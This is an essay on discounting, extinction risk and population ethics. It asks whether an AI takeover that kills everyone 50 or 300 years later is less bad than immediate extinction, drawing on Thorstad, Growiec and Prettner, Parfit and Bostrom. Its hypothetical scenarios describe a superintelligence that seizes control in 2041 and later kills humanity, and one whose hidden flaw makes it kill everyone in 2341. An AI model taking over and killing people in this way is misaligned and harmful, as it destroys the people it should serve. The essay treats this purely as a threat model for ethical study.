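A higher risk of extinction shrinks the expected future, which can make protecting it look less worthwhile. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) examines this effect on people who would otherwise be perfectly patient. People who care only about their own lives discount the future at about m + M, where m is their yearly chance of dying alone and M is the yearly chance that everyone dies. If m is 1.25% and M is 0.1%, their discount rate is 1.35%. People who care about their descendants as much as themselves can ignore m, as long as births replace deaths, because their descendants will enjoy what they don't live to enjoy. They still have to count M, because extinction would kill their descendants too, so their rate is 0.1%.

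Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who learn that extinction is more likely will become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. They make one exception, for people who believe that a particular measure will reduce the danger. These people can approve the measure and lower their estimate of M at the same time.

That exception is large, since anyone who proposes a measure against extinction presumably believes it will reduce the danger. The paradox applies more clearly to things like a forest that takes 200 years to grow. But it doesn't settle how much people gain by reducing one danger when others remain. The philosopher David Thorstad has a stronger argument on that question.

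In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad starts with a simple model in which each century is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The future is then worth v(1 - r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, but at 0.1% it is worth 999 centuries.

Suppose that people can reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, without affecting later centuries. This lowers the chance of extinction by f × r. If humanity does get through the century, it gains that century and the expected future after it, which together are worth v/r. The benefit is therefore

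f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, halving it is more likely to avert a catastrophe, but there is less future to save, and the two effects cancel out. If people can only reduce the risk by a fixed amount, the benefit is smaller when the risk is higher. Cutting it from 20% to 19% is worth a twentieth of a century, compared with half a century for a cut from 2% to 1%.

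Thorstad argues against the claim that preventing an existential catastrophe has *astronomical* value, far beyond that of fighting poverty or disease. In this model, cutting the risk by a trillionth of its level is worth a trillionth of a century. With eight billion people alive, that is less than one year of one person's life, so lifting a few people out of poverty may well do more good.

Larger reductions are still very valuable. If a safety programme cut this century's risk from 20% to 18%, it would be worth ten years of life for the whole world, or 80 billion life-years. That is about as much good as saving 1.3 billion children who would each otherwise lose 60 years. Extinction is also a large loss in this model. At a risk of 20%, surviving the century is worth 500 years of human life, or four trillion life-years. People alive today would account for only 320 billion of those, using Bostrom's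 average of 40 remaining years each. Whether a programme is worth its cost depends mainly on how much it can reduce the risk, which the model does not estimate.

Thorstad considers several ways to restore the astronomical value of reducing the risk. Later centuries might be better than this one, for example because more people live longer lives. If the second century from now is twice as valuable as the first, the third three times as valuable, and so on, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century of human life when the risk is 20% per century, and fifty centuries when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the figures are 4.5 and 49,950 centuries. The assumed risk therefore matters more if the future will be much better, because a pessimist doesn't expect humanity to survive to see it. Thorstad also considers a measure that cuts the risk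 by a tenth in every future century, but at a risk of 20% it would be worth only about 56 years of human life.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) suggests that weaknesses in the arguments for an AI catastrophe may make poverty, global health and climate change more attractive causes. In Thorstad's model, though, doubts about AI risk lower r and lengthen the expected future, which makes it more valuable to reduce any other extinction risk by a given amount.

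### A time of perils

Thorstad thinks the best reply to the argument is that the danger is high now but will soon fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period a "time of perils", in which a civilisation learns to make weapons and machines that could destroy it, and either learns to control them or dies out. People who survive that period could have a very long future.

Thorstad models this with a risk r for the first N centuries and a much lower risk after them. If V_safe is the value of the future once the danger has passed, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

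f × v × [1 - (1 - r)^N] + f × r × (1 - r)^(N-1) × V_safe

The first part covers the perilous centuries and cannot exceed f × v. The second part is the increase in the chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of safety, and it can be enormous. The table shows, in centuries of human life, the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when r is 20%.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
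|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The value is very high only if the danger passes quickly and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time they have left.

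Delay also makes less difference if humanity is in a time of perils, a period of high risk that later ends. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, extinction 300 years from now loses about half as much expected value as extinction today. If the risk is instead 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, extinction in 300 years loses 99.7% as much, because nearly all the expected value lies in the safe centuries and both events would remove almost all of them. Anyone who values the long future and expects the danger to pass soon therefore has very little reason to take the later extinction less seriously.

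Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so far so soon. He examines three reasons that people give for expecting it.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague and tries to make it more precise by asking what greater unity could do. A world government would have at most twenty times as many citizens to protect as a country with 5% of the world's people, and India and China each have more than 15%. Even if a world government cared twenty times as much about extinction, that would be a weak reason to expect the risk to fall 200-fold, from 20% to 0.1%.

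Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a more detailed reason, using a growth model in which a richer society spends more on safety. Thorstad replies that the danger in this model comes from consumption, whereas pessimists worry mainly about new technology, such as AI and engineered diseases. Safety research can itself be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also send one towards it. Countries may also spend too little on safety because each receives only part of the benefit.

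Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total risk from natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 per century. A superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could probably overpower a colony on Mars easily. Colonies around distant stars might be safer, but building them is many centuries away.

These are good reasons not to assume that the danger will pass. But Thorstad explicitly leaves out the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils, which is the most important case in a discussion of superintelligence.

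In reply, Rendall follows Owen Cotton-Barratt in distinguishing a *state risk*, which lasts as long as people remain in a dangerous situation, from a *transition risk*, which they face only once. Nuclear war is a state risk because it could start in any year that nuclear weapons exist. The arrival of superintelligence may be a transition risk. If people face a 10% chance of extinction every century, their chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 1 in 38,000. If they face that 10% chance only once, their chance of surviving that long is 90%, ignoring other dangers.

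Some of the AI risk may also depend on facts that are the same in every century. If superintelligence is impossible, for example, it won't kill anyone in any century. Treating the risk in each century as independent would then exaggerate the long-run danger. This part of Rendall's reply becomes less reassuring as AI systems improve, but it is right about how to calculate the risk.

Rendall also suggests that a benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over its rivals might suppress all other dangers. He puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at five or ten percent, but admits that this is only his own judgement. Even a 5% chance would matter a great deal. Suppose the risk is 20% per century, with a 5% chance that it falls to 0.01% after two centuries and a 95% chance that it never falls. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about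 eight centuries of human life, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. If the danger lasts twenty centuries instead of two, however, the 5% chance adds only 15 years, so Thorstad's requirement that the time of perils be *short* still matters.

The distinction between transition and state risks is harder to apply when harm can be delayed. In scenario C, people live alongside a superintelligence for 300 years and might believe for much of that time that they had survived the transition, even though the takeover in 2041 had already made their deaths unavoidable. Surviving the arrival of superintelligence ends the danger only if the system is safe or people can still correct it. Even then, someone else might later build a misaligned one, and Rendall accepts that some risk could persist unless a benign system keeps its advantage permanently.

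### When nobody knows the hazard

So far each calculation has used a known hazard, but estimates of the hazard differ by a factor of ten or more. To combine them, we should average the discount factors they imply, rather than average the estimates and discount at the result. Weitzman (1998) showed this in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* for interest rates, which might be high in a century if some unimagined technology makes people rich, or low if progress is disappointing.

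The same mathematics applies to survival. Suppose the yearly hazard is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, and never changes. The average hazard is then 0.505%.

| Years from now | Survival if the hazard is 1% | Survival if it is 0.01% | Average survival | Survival at the average hazard | Effective yearly rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 99.5% | 80% | 78% | 0.38% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% | 68% | 60% | 0.28% |
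| 300 | 5% | 97% | 51% | 22% | 0.06% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 95% | 48% | 8% | 0.02% |

The average chance of survival is 68% after 100 years and 48% after 500. Somebody who used the average hazard would get the 100-year figure roughly right but the 500-year figure badly wrong.

The effective rate falls even though neither possible world becomes safer. If humanity is still alive in 500 years, the hazard was almost certainly 0.01%, because people would very probably have died out under the higher one. After that, most of the remaining risk comes from the safer world.

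Weitzman's proof follows the same reasoning. If the possible hazards are h1, h2 and so on, with probabilities p1, p2 and so on, average survival is

A(t) = p1 × e^(-h1 t) + p2 × e^(-h2 t) + ...

The effective rate at t is an average of the hazards, in which each one has a weight proportional to its own term in this sum. If h1 is the lowest, the weight of h2 compared with that of h1 is

(p2/p1) × e^(-(h2 - h1)t)

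This shrinks towards zero as t grows, and the same happens to every other hazard above h1. Eventually only the lowest one matters.

Economists have argued about whether averaging discount factors is right for interest rates, since averaging the future value of an investment seems to give the opposite result. This problem doesn't arise for survival, because if two hazards are equally likely, the chance of being alive in 500 years is the average of the chances under each. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* reports a matching result by Sozou about stored rewards, such as an animal's hidden food. A constant, known risk of losing them justifies a constant discount rate, while an uncertain risk justifies one that falls with the delay. Governments have also used Weitzman's reasoning. According to Freeman, Groom and Pizer, Britain and France adopted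 discount rates that decline over time.

Uncertainty about the hazard has an even stronger effect on the loss of the whole future than on the expected number of deaths. In the example, the chance that humanity would still exist after 300 years is only 51%, so the eight billion victims of the AI in scenario C count as about 4.1 billion. But the expected future is 100 years long if the hazard is 1% and 10,000 years long if it is 0.01%. Nearly all of the expected loss therefore comes from the safer case, in which humanity would very probably have survived the 300 years. Averaging the loss formula over the two cases shows that extinction in 300 years loses 96% as much as extinction now.

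A pessimist could object that the low hazard should get far less than an equal chance. If its chance is only 1%, humanity's chance of lasting 300 years drops to about 6%. Extinction at that date would still lose about half as much as extinction now. Some people will be uneasy with a conclusion that depends so heavily on an unlikely possibility. Thorstad has a related worry about arguments from infinite value, which can let very small chances of an enormous gain dominate a decision.

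The problem gets worse if h might be arbitrarily close to zero. Brody and Hughston consider a spread of rates in which lower ones are always more likely than higher ones (an exponential distribution). If the average rate is L, the discount factor is

1/(1 + Lt)

If L is Stern's 0.1%, humanity has a 1 in 11 chance of surviving 10,000 years. When Rendall uses 0.1% as a known hazard instead, he gets a chance of less than 1 in 22,000, which he finds much too low. But the formula with L makes the expected length of the future infinite, because there is always some chance that the hazard is almost zero.

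Natural dangers limit how long humanity can expect to survive, unless people learn to prevent them. Ord estimates the natural risk at 1 in 10,000 per century, or about one in a million per year. If the risk never fell below that level, humanity's expected future would be at most a million years. If it were also the only danger, a delay of 300 years would reduce the weight of a later catastrophe by only 0.03%.

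## Does it matter that the victims of a later catastrophe may not be born yet?

The AI kills eight billion people in each of the three scenarios, but the victims are not all the same people. In scenario A, every victim is alive at the takeover in 2041. In scenario B, most of the victims are born after the takeover, and in scenario C all of them are.

Suppose that everybody lives to 80 unless the AI kills them first, and that there are equally many people of every age. The average person then has 40 years left, which matches Bostrom's figure. If the AI kills everyone at the takeover, they lose a total of 320 billion years of life. If it waits fifty years, five billion of those people will already have died of old age. The other three billion, who were under 30 at the takeover, will be between 50 and 80 and will lose an average of 15 years each. If it waits 300 years, everyone who was alive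 at the takeover will already have died of old age.

| | Victims alive at the takeover | Years of life they lose | Victims born later | Years of life they lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 8 billion | 320 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Scenario B | 3 billion | 45 billion | 5 billion | 275 billion |
| Scenario C | 0 | 0 | 8 billion | 320 billion |

The total loss is the same in every row, so anyone who thinks the change of victims makes the later killing less serious must think that the years in the last column count for less, or for nothing. Partiality towards nearer people would only make those years count for less. On some person-affecting views, which hold that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, they would not count at all.

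### Being killed and never being born

Extinction combines the early deaths of everyone alive at the time with the loss of all later generations. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that many people think the deaths are only part of what would be terrible about extinction. Even if humanity survives, billions of people will die, many of them horribly and too young, but others will outlive them.

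Early deaths and the loss of future generations can happen separately. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, discusses a novel by P. D. James in which people have become infertile and the last generation is growing old. Nobody in this world has to die early, but no more people will be born. A pandemic that killed half the world would cut billions of lives short but leave survivors who could have children.

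Delaying the catastrophe changes who the AI kills, but all of its victims exist when they die, even those born after the takeover. Suppose that a woman is born in 2060 and would have lived to 80, but the AI kills her in 2091. By then she has had a childhood, friends and perhaps a job, and she loses 49 years of life. The objection that nobody can harm people who don't exist doesn't apply to her. It is more relevant to someone who would have been born in 2100 if the AI had spared humanity, because that person never exists and it is hard to say who suffers that loss.

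Doubts about the value of humanity's future concern only the missing generations. Mogensen describes philosophers who think that human lives contain too much suffering to be worth starting, or that animals would be better off without people. Someone might also hope that conscious AI systems would lead good lives after humans were gone, and Mogensen counts every being with moral status, human or not, towards the value of the future. Even if one of these views is right, the woman still loses her 49 years.

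### Whose interests count?

*The Nonidentity Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from the idea that what is bad must be bad for someone. It recounts the philosopher Jan Narveson's claim that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On impersonal views, however, the absence of good future lives is a loss in itself.

People who accept Narveson's slogan can still disagree about whose interests matter. The narrowest view counts only people who are alive when somebody makes the decision. Bostrom uses this view for the person-affecting perspective in his 2026 model of when to build superintelligence. On this view, scenario B is much less serious than scenario A, and the killing in scenario C doesn't matter at all.

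This verdict depends on when someone makes the judgement. In scenario B, the people alive in 2041 stand to lose 45 billion years of life. The loss is about 151 billion years for those alive in 2066 and 320 billion for those alive just before the killing, although the AI's attack is the same in each case. In scenario C, a government that held this view would in 2041 see no reason to prevent the deaths, but by 2340 it would see every reason to. The killing cannot be prevented after the takeover in 2041, so the only people who could prevent it are those who, on this view, have no reason to care about it.

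A broader view counts everyone who will exist whatever we choose, so whether future victims count depends on whether the choice affects who is born. Suppose developers are certain to build a superintelligence, and an engineer could remove a hidden flaw that would otherwise make it kill everyone in 2341. Until then, the system would behave the same with or without the flaw, so the same people would be born and all eight billion victims count. Parfit has a similar example, in which a lazy technician doesn't check a tank of nuclear waste and a leak kills thousands of people two centuries later.

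If the choice is instead whether to build the superintelligence at all, that choice will change who is born. Hardly anyone born long afterwards would exist under both options, so the broader view has almost the same implications as the narrowest one.

The widest person-affecting view counts everyone who ever exists, but not people who merely might have existed. On this view, the killing deprives its victims of a total of 320 billion years of life in every scenario, and the generations who are never born because of it add nothing to the harm.

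The table shows the loss from the killing in billions of years of life, with the takeover as the moment of choice. If the moment of choice were instead the developers' decision in 2036, the narrowest view would count a loss of 281 billion years in scenario A and 31 billion in scenario B.

| Who counts | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive at the takeover | 320 | 45 | 0 |
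| People who will exist either way, when the choice is whether to build the AI | 320 | About 45 | 0 |
| People who will exist either way, when the choice is whether to remove a hidden flaw | 320 | 320 | 320 |
| Everyone who ever exists | 320 | 320 | 320 |
| Impersonal view | 320, plus the missing generations | 320, plus the missing generations | 320, plus the missing generations |

On the widest view too, the killing is equally bad in all three scenarios. But that view may still imply that there was nothing wrong with the decision to build the AI, because the victims in scenario C might never have existed without it.

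### The risky policy

Parfit imagines a community choosing between two energy policies. Both are safe for at least two centuries, but one, the Risky Policy, carries dangers after that. It also gives people a slightly higher standard of living in the meantime. The community chooses it, and two centuries later a catastrophe kills and injures thousands of people.

Victims who are not yet born would never have existed under the safer policy. If your parents had conceived a month earlier or later, their child would have been somebody else. A large policy changes whom people meet and when they have children, and the effects spread with each generation. Even a small disruption can change who is born. Parfit mentions that a miners' strike in 1974 made British television close down an hour early, which must have changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. He also asks how many people could truly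 say they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways.

Superintelligence would probably change daily life more than railways did, and so change which people are born. Nobody alive in 2341 would have existed if the developers had decided not to build it. A man whom the AI kills at 40 would not otherwise have lived to 80, because he would never have been born. If his forty years were worth living, the decision to build the AI was not worse for him. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

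In scenario B, the problem applies to only some of the people who die in the attack. A victim who is 55 in 2091 was already five at the takeover and would have lived longer without the AI. A victim who is 45 was born five years after the takeover and very probably would not have existed without it. If an act can be wrong only when it is worse for somebody, the developers have wronged the older victim but not the younger one, which is very hard to believe.

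The argument also assumes that the victims' lives are worth living. If the AI kept people in misery before killing them, they could complain about having been born. A baby it killed a few days after birth would have had almost no life to weigh against the harm.

Parfit considers three answers to the non-identity problem. If a choice is worse for nobody, that might remove every objection to it, weaken the objection, or make no difference. He is sure that some objection to the Risky Policy remains, and he is inclined to think it is just as strong as it would be if the policy were worse for someone.

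Parfit defends this with two medical programmes, only one of which a government can afford. One would test pregnant women for a condition that gives the child they are carrying a handicap, and treat it. The other would test women before they conceive for a different condition, which causes the same handicap but disappears within two months, and advise them to wait. With either programme, 1,000 children a year would be born healthy instead of handicapped. The pregnancy programme would help children who would otherwise have been born handicapped, while the other would lead to different children being born. Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile, and would prefer whichever helped in a few more cases.

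This suggests a principle that compares lives regardless of whose they are. Parfit says that if the same number of people will live in either outcome, the outcome in which people have worse lives is worse. But extinction changes the number of people, because no one would live after 2341, so the principle as it stands does not apply to scenario C. Parfit thought a wider principle was needed but did not claim to have found it.

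Total utilitarianism, which ranks futures by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, is one candidate. It easily explains why the Risky Policy is bad, and it implies that the missing generations would be an enormous loss. But it also implies that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller population of very happy people, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ranking futures by average wellbeing avoids this, but then it can be wrong to have a very happy child just because everyone else is even happier. These difficulties are good reasons to be unsure how bad the missing generations would be, but they give us little reason to doubt that killing eight billion people in 2341 is as bad as killing eight billion in 2041.

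### Can the later victims complain?

Some philosophers accept that the victims have no complaint. David Boonin argues that the Risky Policy and similar choices are not wrong. He says they seem wrong because people who are badly off have usually been made worse off by somebody, and we find it hard to remember that these cases are exceptions. *The Nonidentity Problem* replies that people who fully understand this still think such choices are wrong.

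David Heyd, who also accepts the person-affecting intuition, points out that many of these choices harm other people too. If someone buries glass in a wood before conceiving a child, doing so may affect which child they have, but the glass can still cut a neighbour's child who would have existed anyway. Heyd's point helps with scenario B, where three billion of the victims were alive at the takeover, but not with the deaths in scenario C.

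Another reply is that developers can violate people's rights without making them worse off. *The Nonidentity Problem* cites James Woodward's example of an airline agent who refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race. The plane then crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life, but the agent still violated his right not to face racial discrimination. Similarly, the people of 2341 have a right not to be killed, and developers might violate it by building the system that kills them, even if those people would not otherwise exist.

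Parfit objects that people who are glad to be alive may in effect give up such a right. We might assume that future people would agree to the decision that created them, as doctors assume that an unconscious patient would agree to a life-saving operation. This reply is good when a burden is inseparable from a person's existence, as with some genetic conditions, but much weaker when somebody kills that person. The people of 2341 may be glad that the developers built the AI, because they would not have been born otherwise, but they gain nothing from being killed by it.

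The developers could answer that the same people could not have existed without the danger, since a safer system would have led to different births. Gregory Kavka's example of a slave child shows why this is a poor excuse. A couple accepts $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child's life is still worth living, and without the contract the child would very probably never have existed. Kavka calls what the couple does outrageous, and few people would change their minds on learning that the child owes its existence to the contract.

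Another objection is that an appeal to rights would also condemn people who seem blameless. If an enslaved couple has a child who is certain to be a slave, the child's rights will be violated, but most people would not blame the parents. One response is that the couple who sell their child exploit it, while the enslaved couple do not. Developers who profit from a system and leave later generations to bear the danger look more like the couple who sell their child. Developers who were merely careless and gained nothing would be harder to accuse of exploitation.

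An act can also harm people without leaving them worse off overall. In Seana Shiffrin's example, somebody drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift, and it hits the recipient on the head. The injury is a harm, even if the gold more than makes up for it. Elizabeth Harman likewise thinks that causing pain, disease or death is enough to harm someone. Critics say that on such accounts a heart surgeon harms a patient just by opening his chest, so we still need to know which harms are objectionable. The surgeon can at least defend the operation on the grounds that the patient needed it, but nobody could defend the killing in 2341 that way.

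These replies disagree about why the Risky Policy is wrong, but there is also a more practical reason to doubt that identity matters. Suppose a safety test would reveal a hidden flaw in the AI that developers could fix immediately. If the test runs overnight and doesn't delay the release, the same people will probably be born either way. If it takes a month and delays the release, different people will be born. On the view that wrongs require victims, skipping the overnight test wrongs eight billion people in 2341, while skipping the month-long test wrongs none of them. That can't be right, because both groups of developers take the same risk with the same number of lives.

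### What the extra years are worth

People alive at the takeover live a total of 275 billion more years in scenario B than in scenario A. Five billion of them live to 80, as they would have without the AI, and three billion live for another fifty years before it kills them. Another five billion people are born and live for 25 years on average, which adds a further 125 billion years.

The people alive at the takeover will all have died of old age within 80 years, so they do no better in scenario C than they would if the AI waited only 80 years. Whether the additional births make scenario C better depends on whether creating happy people is good. If life under the AI were worse than not existing, each extra year would make the outcome worse.

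If an AI has already taken over and will eventually kill everyone, people have excellent reason to hope that it waits fifty years. But developers deciding whether to build the system cannot count those years as a benefit, because people would have lived through them anyway without a takeover. Giving a man a slow poison instead of a fast one is less bad, but it does not give him the years before the poison takes effect. If the AI cured diseases or made people happier in the meantime, developers could count that improvement in its favour, but would have to weigh it against the killing.

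A similar mistake can make extinction look trivial. Mogensen considers an argument that extinction is never a great tragedy, because whatever caused it would otherwise have caused it slightly later. He compares this to a problem about ordinary deaths, which Jeff McMahan illustrates with a young woman who steps in front of a bus and is killed. If she had not died that day, she might have died of her injuries a few weeks later. Compared with that, she lost only a few weeks of life. But most people would say she lost decades, because they compare her death with a life in which the bus didn't hit her.

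An AI that failed to kill everyone in 2091 might succeed in 2092. In that case, stopping only the first attack would have given people one more year of life. But the takeover would still have deprived them of more than one year, since without it they could have lived to old age.

### Caring about what happens after we die

Even someone who counts only people alive at the takeover might care about scenario C. Scheffler asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks few people would say that this doesn't matter because they won't be there to see it. Someone could object that people only want to avoid the distress of thinking about it. Scheffler replies that the thought wouldn't distress them unless the destruction itself mattered to them.

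Part of the horror is that the asteroid would kill their friends and children. In James's novel, people are infertile but can still live full lives, and Scheffler still expects widespread apathy and despair. Some projects would obviously lose their point, such as cancer research, which may take decades to succeed and is valuable largely because it could help a great many people over a long time. People also keep up traditions, languages and communities that they hope will outlive them. James imagines that even food, music and sex would lose some of their appeal. Scheffler finds this plausible, but admits that all of it is conjecture and that people would vary.

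If he is right, the zero for scenario C in the narrowest view is too low. A woman who spends her life preserving a language has an interest in what happens to it after she dies, and an AI that kills everyone who speaks it defeats that interest. This is so even if she never knows about it, just as ignoring a man's will defeats his interest even though he never finds out.

But this concern is probably weaker when the catastrophe is 300 years away. In Scheffler's examples, humanity ends within a month of a person's death or within a single generation. In scenario C, a cancer treatment discovered in 2060 would save lives for 281 years, so the research would still be well worth doing. Scheffler also notes that human life will end eventually, and most people manage to live with that. His argument therefore gives people alive at the takeover a stronger reason to worry about scenario B than about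 scenario C.

Whether people knew about the catastrophe in advance would also affect how good the extra years were. If people learned in 2041 that the AI would kill everyone in 2091, many might spend the next fifty years in something like the despair James describes. If they didn't know, they could be happy while working on projects already certain to fail.

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, offers a reason to sustain humanity that doesn't depend on anyone's projects. He contrasts the idea that we should maximise the number of happy lives with the idea that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. If humanity has final value, the appropriate response is to try to sustain it. Someone can therefore object to extinction in 2341 without thinking that more happy people always make the world better. Similarly, a person who values an ancient forest for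 its own sake would object to a disease that was certain to destroy it in 300 years, even though she would much rather lose it then than tomorrow.

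## Does discounting favour building superintelligence sooner, later or never?

Building a superintelligence could bring benefits and could also kill people, and discounting gives less weight to whichever comes later. It therefore strengthens the case for building if the benefits would come quickly and the deaths only after a long delay, and weakens it if everyone might die at the launch and the benefits would take centuries to enjoy. The answer also depends on whether we count only people alive today or everyone who might ever live.

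### Waiting for the sake of the distant future

In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considered what is lost by delaying advanced technology. Such technology could eventually support an enormous number of good lives, so from an impersonal perspective every year of delay is a large loss. But Bostrom notes in his 2026 paper that even a very long delay can be worthwhile from this perspective if it makes extinction less likely.

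Humanity would lose only a few years of a very long future through a delay, but all of it through extinction. Suppose advanced technology would give humanity a billion good years, and that life before it counts for little in comparison. A ten-year delay would then lose ten of those years, while reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save ten million of them on average.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the view that AI needs a different kind of analysis from housing policy, medicine or even war, and names this essay as that view's intellectual foundation. One way to reject the view would be to adopt a high rate of pure time preference (δ). With δ at 3% a year, a billion years count as about 33, so reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only four months. With δ at 0.1%,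 the same reduction justifies a delay of ten years.

A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises, adds the chance that something else destroys humanity during the wait. Let P be the risk of extinction if the launch happens now, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and h the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. With time preference included, it is worth waiting as long as

r × P > (h + δ) × (1 - P)

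The left side is how much the chance of a successful launch improves each year, and the right side is how much value is lost with each year of waiting, through other disasters and through impatience.

If P starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and h is 0.1%, someone with no time preference should wait about 38 years, until P is 0.9%. With δ at 3%, they should launch after seven and a half years, when P is 23%. Here discounting favours an earlier launch, because nearly everything of value comes after the launch.

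### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause human extinction in any given year. Growiec and Prettner describe this as a one-off risk, whereas in their own model an AI can also cause extinction long after it takes over.

A simple version of the problem shows how the trade-off works. While the AI runs, consumption grows by g a year and the yearly chance of extinction is h. The society can switch the AI off at any time, after which the danger ends and consumption stays where it is. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Running the AI a little longer is worthwhile until

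v = g/h

If growth is 10% and the risk is 1%, the society should stop running the AI when v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, reaches ten. Suppose v is six today. When η is 1, v rises by 0.1 a year, so the society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would then be 55 times higher, but the chance of extinction over that period would be one in three. When η is 2, extra goods lose their value faster, so v reaches ten after only four and a half years, and the total risk of extinction is about 4%.

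The discount rate doesn't appear in this rule because discounting shrinks the extra consumption and the extinction by the same proportion. Both would start at once and last for ever.

Jones also considers an AI that reduces ordinary deaths, for example by curing diseases. According to Bostrom, this benefit greatly increases the risk that the society should accept. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra goods do, and people may reasonably risk their lives for a good chance of living much longer.

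### Extinction that comes later

Growiec and Prettner compare a future without an AI takeover, in which consumption grows by 1.75% a year, with one in which an AI takes over and consumption grows much faster. Their imaginary planner chooses the future with more total wellbeing, after discounting at a rate of ρ. Wellbeing depends on consumption as follows:

u(C) = (C^(1-η) - 1)/(1 - η)

Here C is consumption as a multiple of what people need to survive, and the dead have a wellbeing of zero. Growiec and Prettner call η risk aversion and prefer a value of 1.5.

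With ρ at 3% and growth of 30% after the takeover, the planner accepts certain extinction only if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover. The planner accepts a risk of up to 0.28% if extinction would be immediate, and up to 1.24% if it would come after 50 years. (One passage in the paper gives the first limit as 0.0028%, but the table shows 0.0028 as a proportion.)

A single exchange rate explains all three figures. When η is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling, and at 30% growth people soon come close to it. If the ceiling is U, an endless future at that level is worth U/ρ. Extinction at date T removes only the part after T, which is worth (U/ρ) × e^(-ρT), by the same calculation as for a constant hazard rate. A chance p of immediate extinction costs p × U/ρ on average. The two losses are equal when

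p = e^(-ρT)

At 3%, certain extinction in 196 years therefore has the same weight as a 0.28% chance of extinction today. Extinction in 50 years has 22% of the weight of immediate extinction, so the planner can accept a risk about 4.5 times higher, or 1.26%. Growiec and Prettner's figure is slightly lower because their example also includes a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction.

The table shows how the limits change with the discount rate, with η at 1.5 and growth at 30%.

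| Discount rate ρ | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction | Highest acceptable immediate risk | Highest acceptable risk of extinction after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3,567 years | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 613 years | 0.22% | 0.35% |
| 3% | 196 years | 0.28% | 1.24% |
| 5% | 118 years | 0.28% | 3.3% |

Suppose the AI in scenarios B and C makes people 30% richer every year until it kills them. At a discount rate of 3%, the planner would refuse to build the AI in scenario B, which kills everyone after 50 years, but would build the one in scenario C, which is certain to kill everyone after 300 years, because extinction that late counts the same as a 0.012% chance of extinction today. At a rate of 0.2%, scenario C counts the same as a 55% chance of immediate extinction, and the planner would refuse to build either AI.

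A discount rate of 3% is high because it applies directly to wellbeing, so there is no need to allow for people getting richer. Freeman and Groom recommended only 0.5% for δ, and at that rate the earliest acceptable date in this model would be about 1,300 years after the takeover. Growiec and Prettner also treat 3% as the rate after subtracting population growth. If the population grew by 1% a year, the planner would be discounting each person's wellbeing by 4% a year.

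If the planner did not discount and humanity would otherwise last forever, the planner would reject certain extinction at any date, because extinction would replace a future of infinite value with one of finite value. A constant yearly risk of extinction works like a discount rate, so the 0.2% row also describes a planner with no time preference who sees a 0.2% yearly risk from other causes. Even this planner would refuse an AI that was certain to kill everyone in 3,000 years.

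An AI might reduce those other risks, which would be a reason to build it. But Growiec and Prettner think AI is a far greater danger than the risks it could remove. They estimate that humanity would survive for at least a few hundred thousand years on average if it faced only natural dangers, and that a superintelligence without guaranteed alignment could reduce this to decades.

The planner also accepts only very small risks that never go away. In one version of the model, the yearly chance of extinction rises with consumption towards a fixed maximum. The planner accepts this maximum only if it is no higher than about 1 in 11,000 at a discount rate of 3%, or 1 in 625,000 at 0.2%.

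### Patience and immediate risk

A patient planner accepts less risk of late extinction because the years after it count for more. How patience affects the planner's tolerance for immediate risk is less clear, since it gives more weight both to what people would lose and to what they would gain from faster growth.

When η is 1, wellbeing has no ceiling, and people in the fast-growing economy keep getting further ahead of those in the slow one. A patient planner gives this distant gain more weight, so the highest acceptable immediate risk rises from 45% at a discount rate of 3% to 88% at 0.2%. But if extinction is certain, the same drop in the discount rate makes the planner stricter, and the earliest acceptable date for extinction moves from 42 years away to 267.

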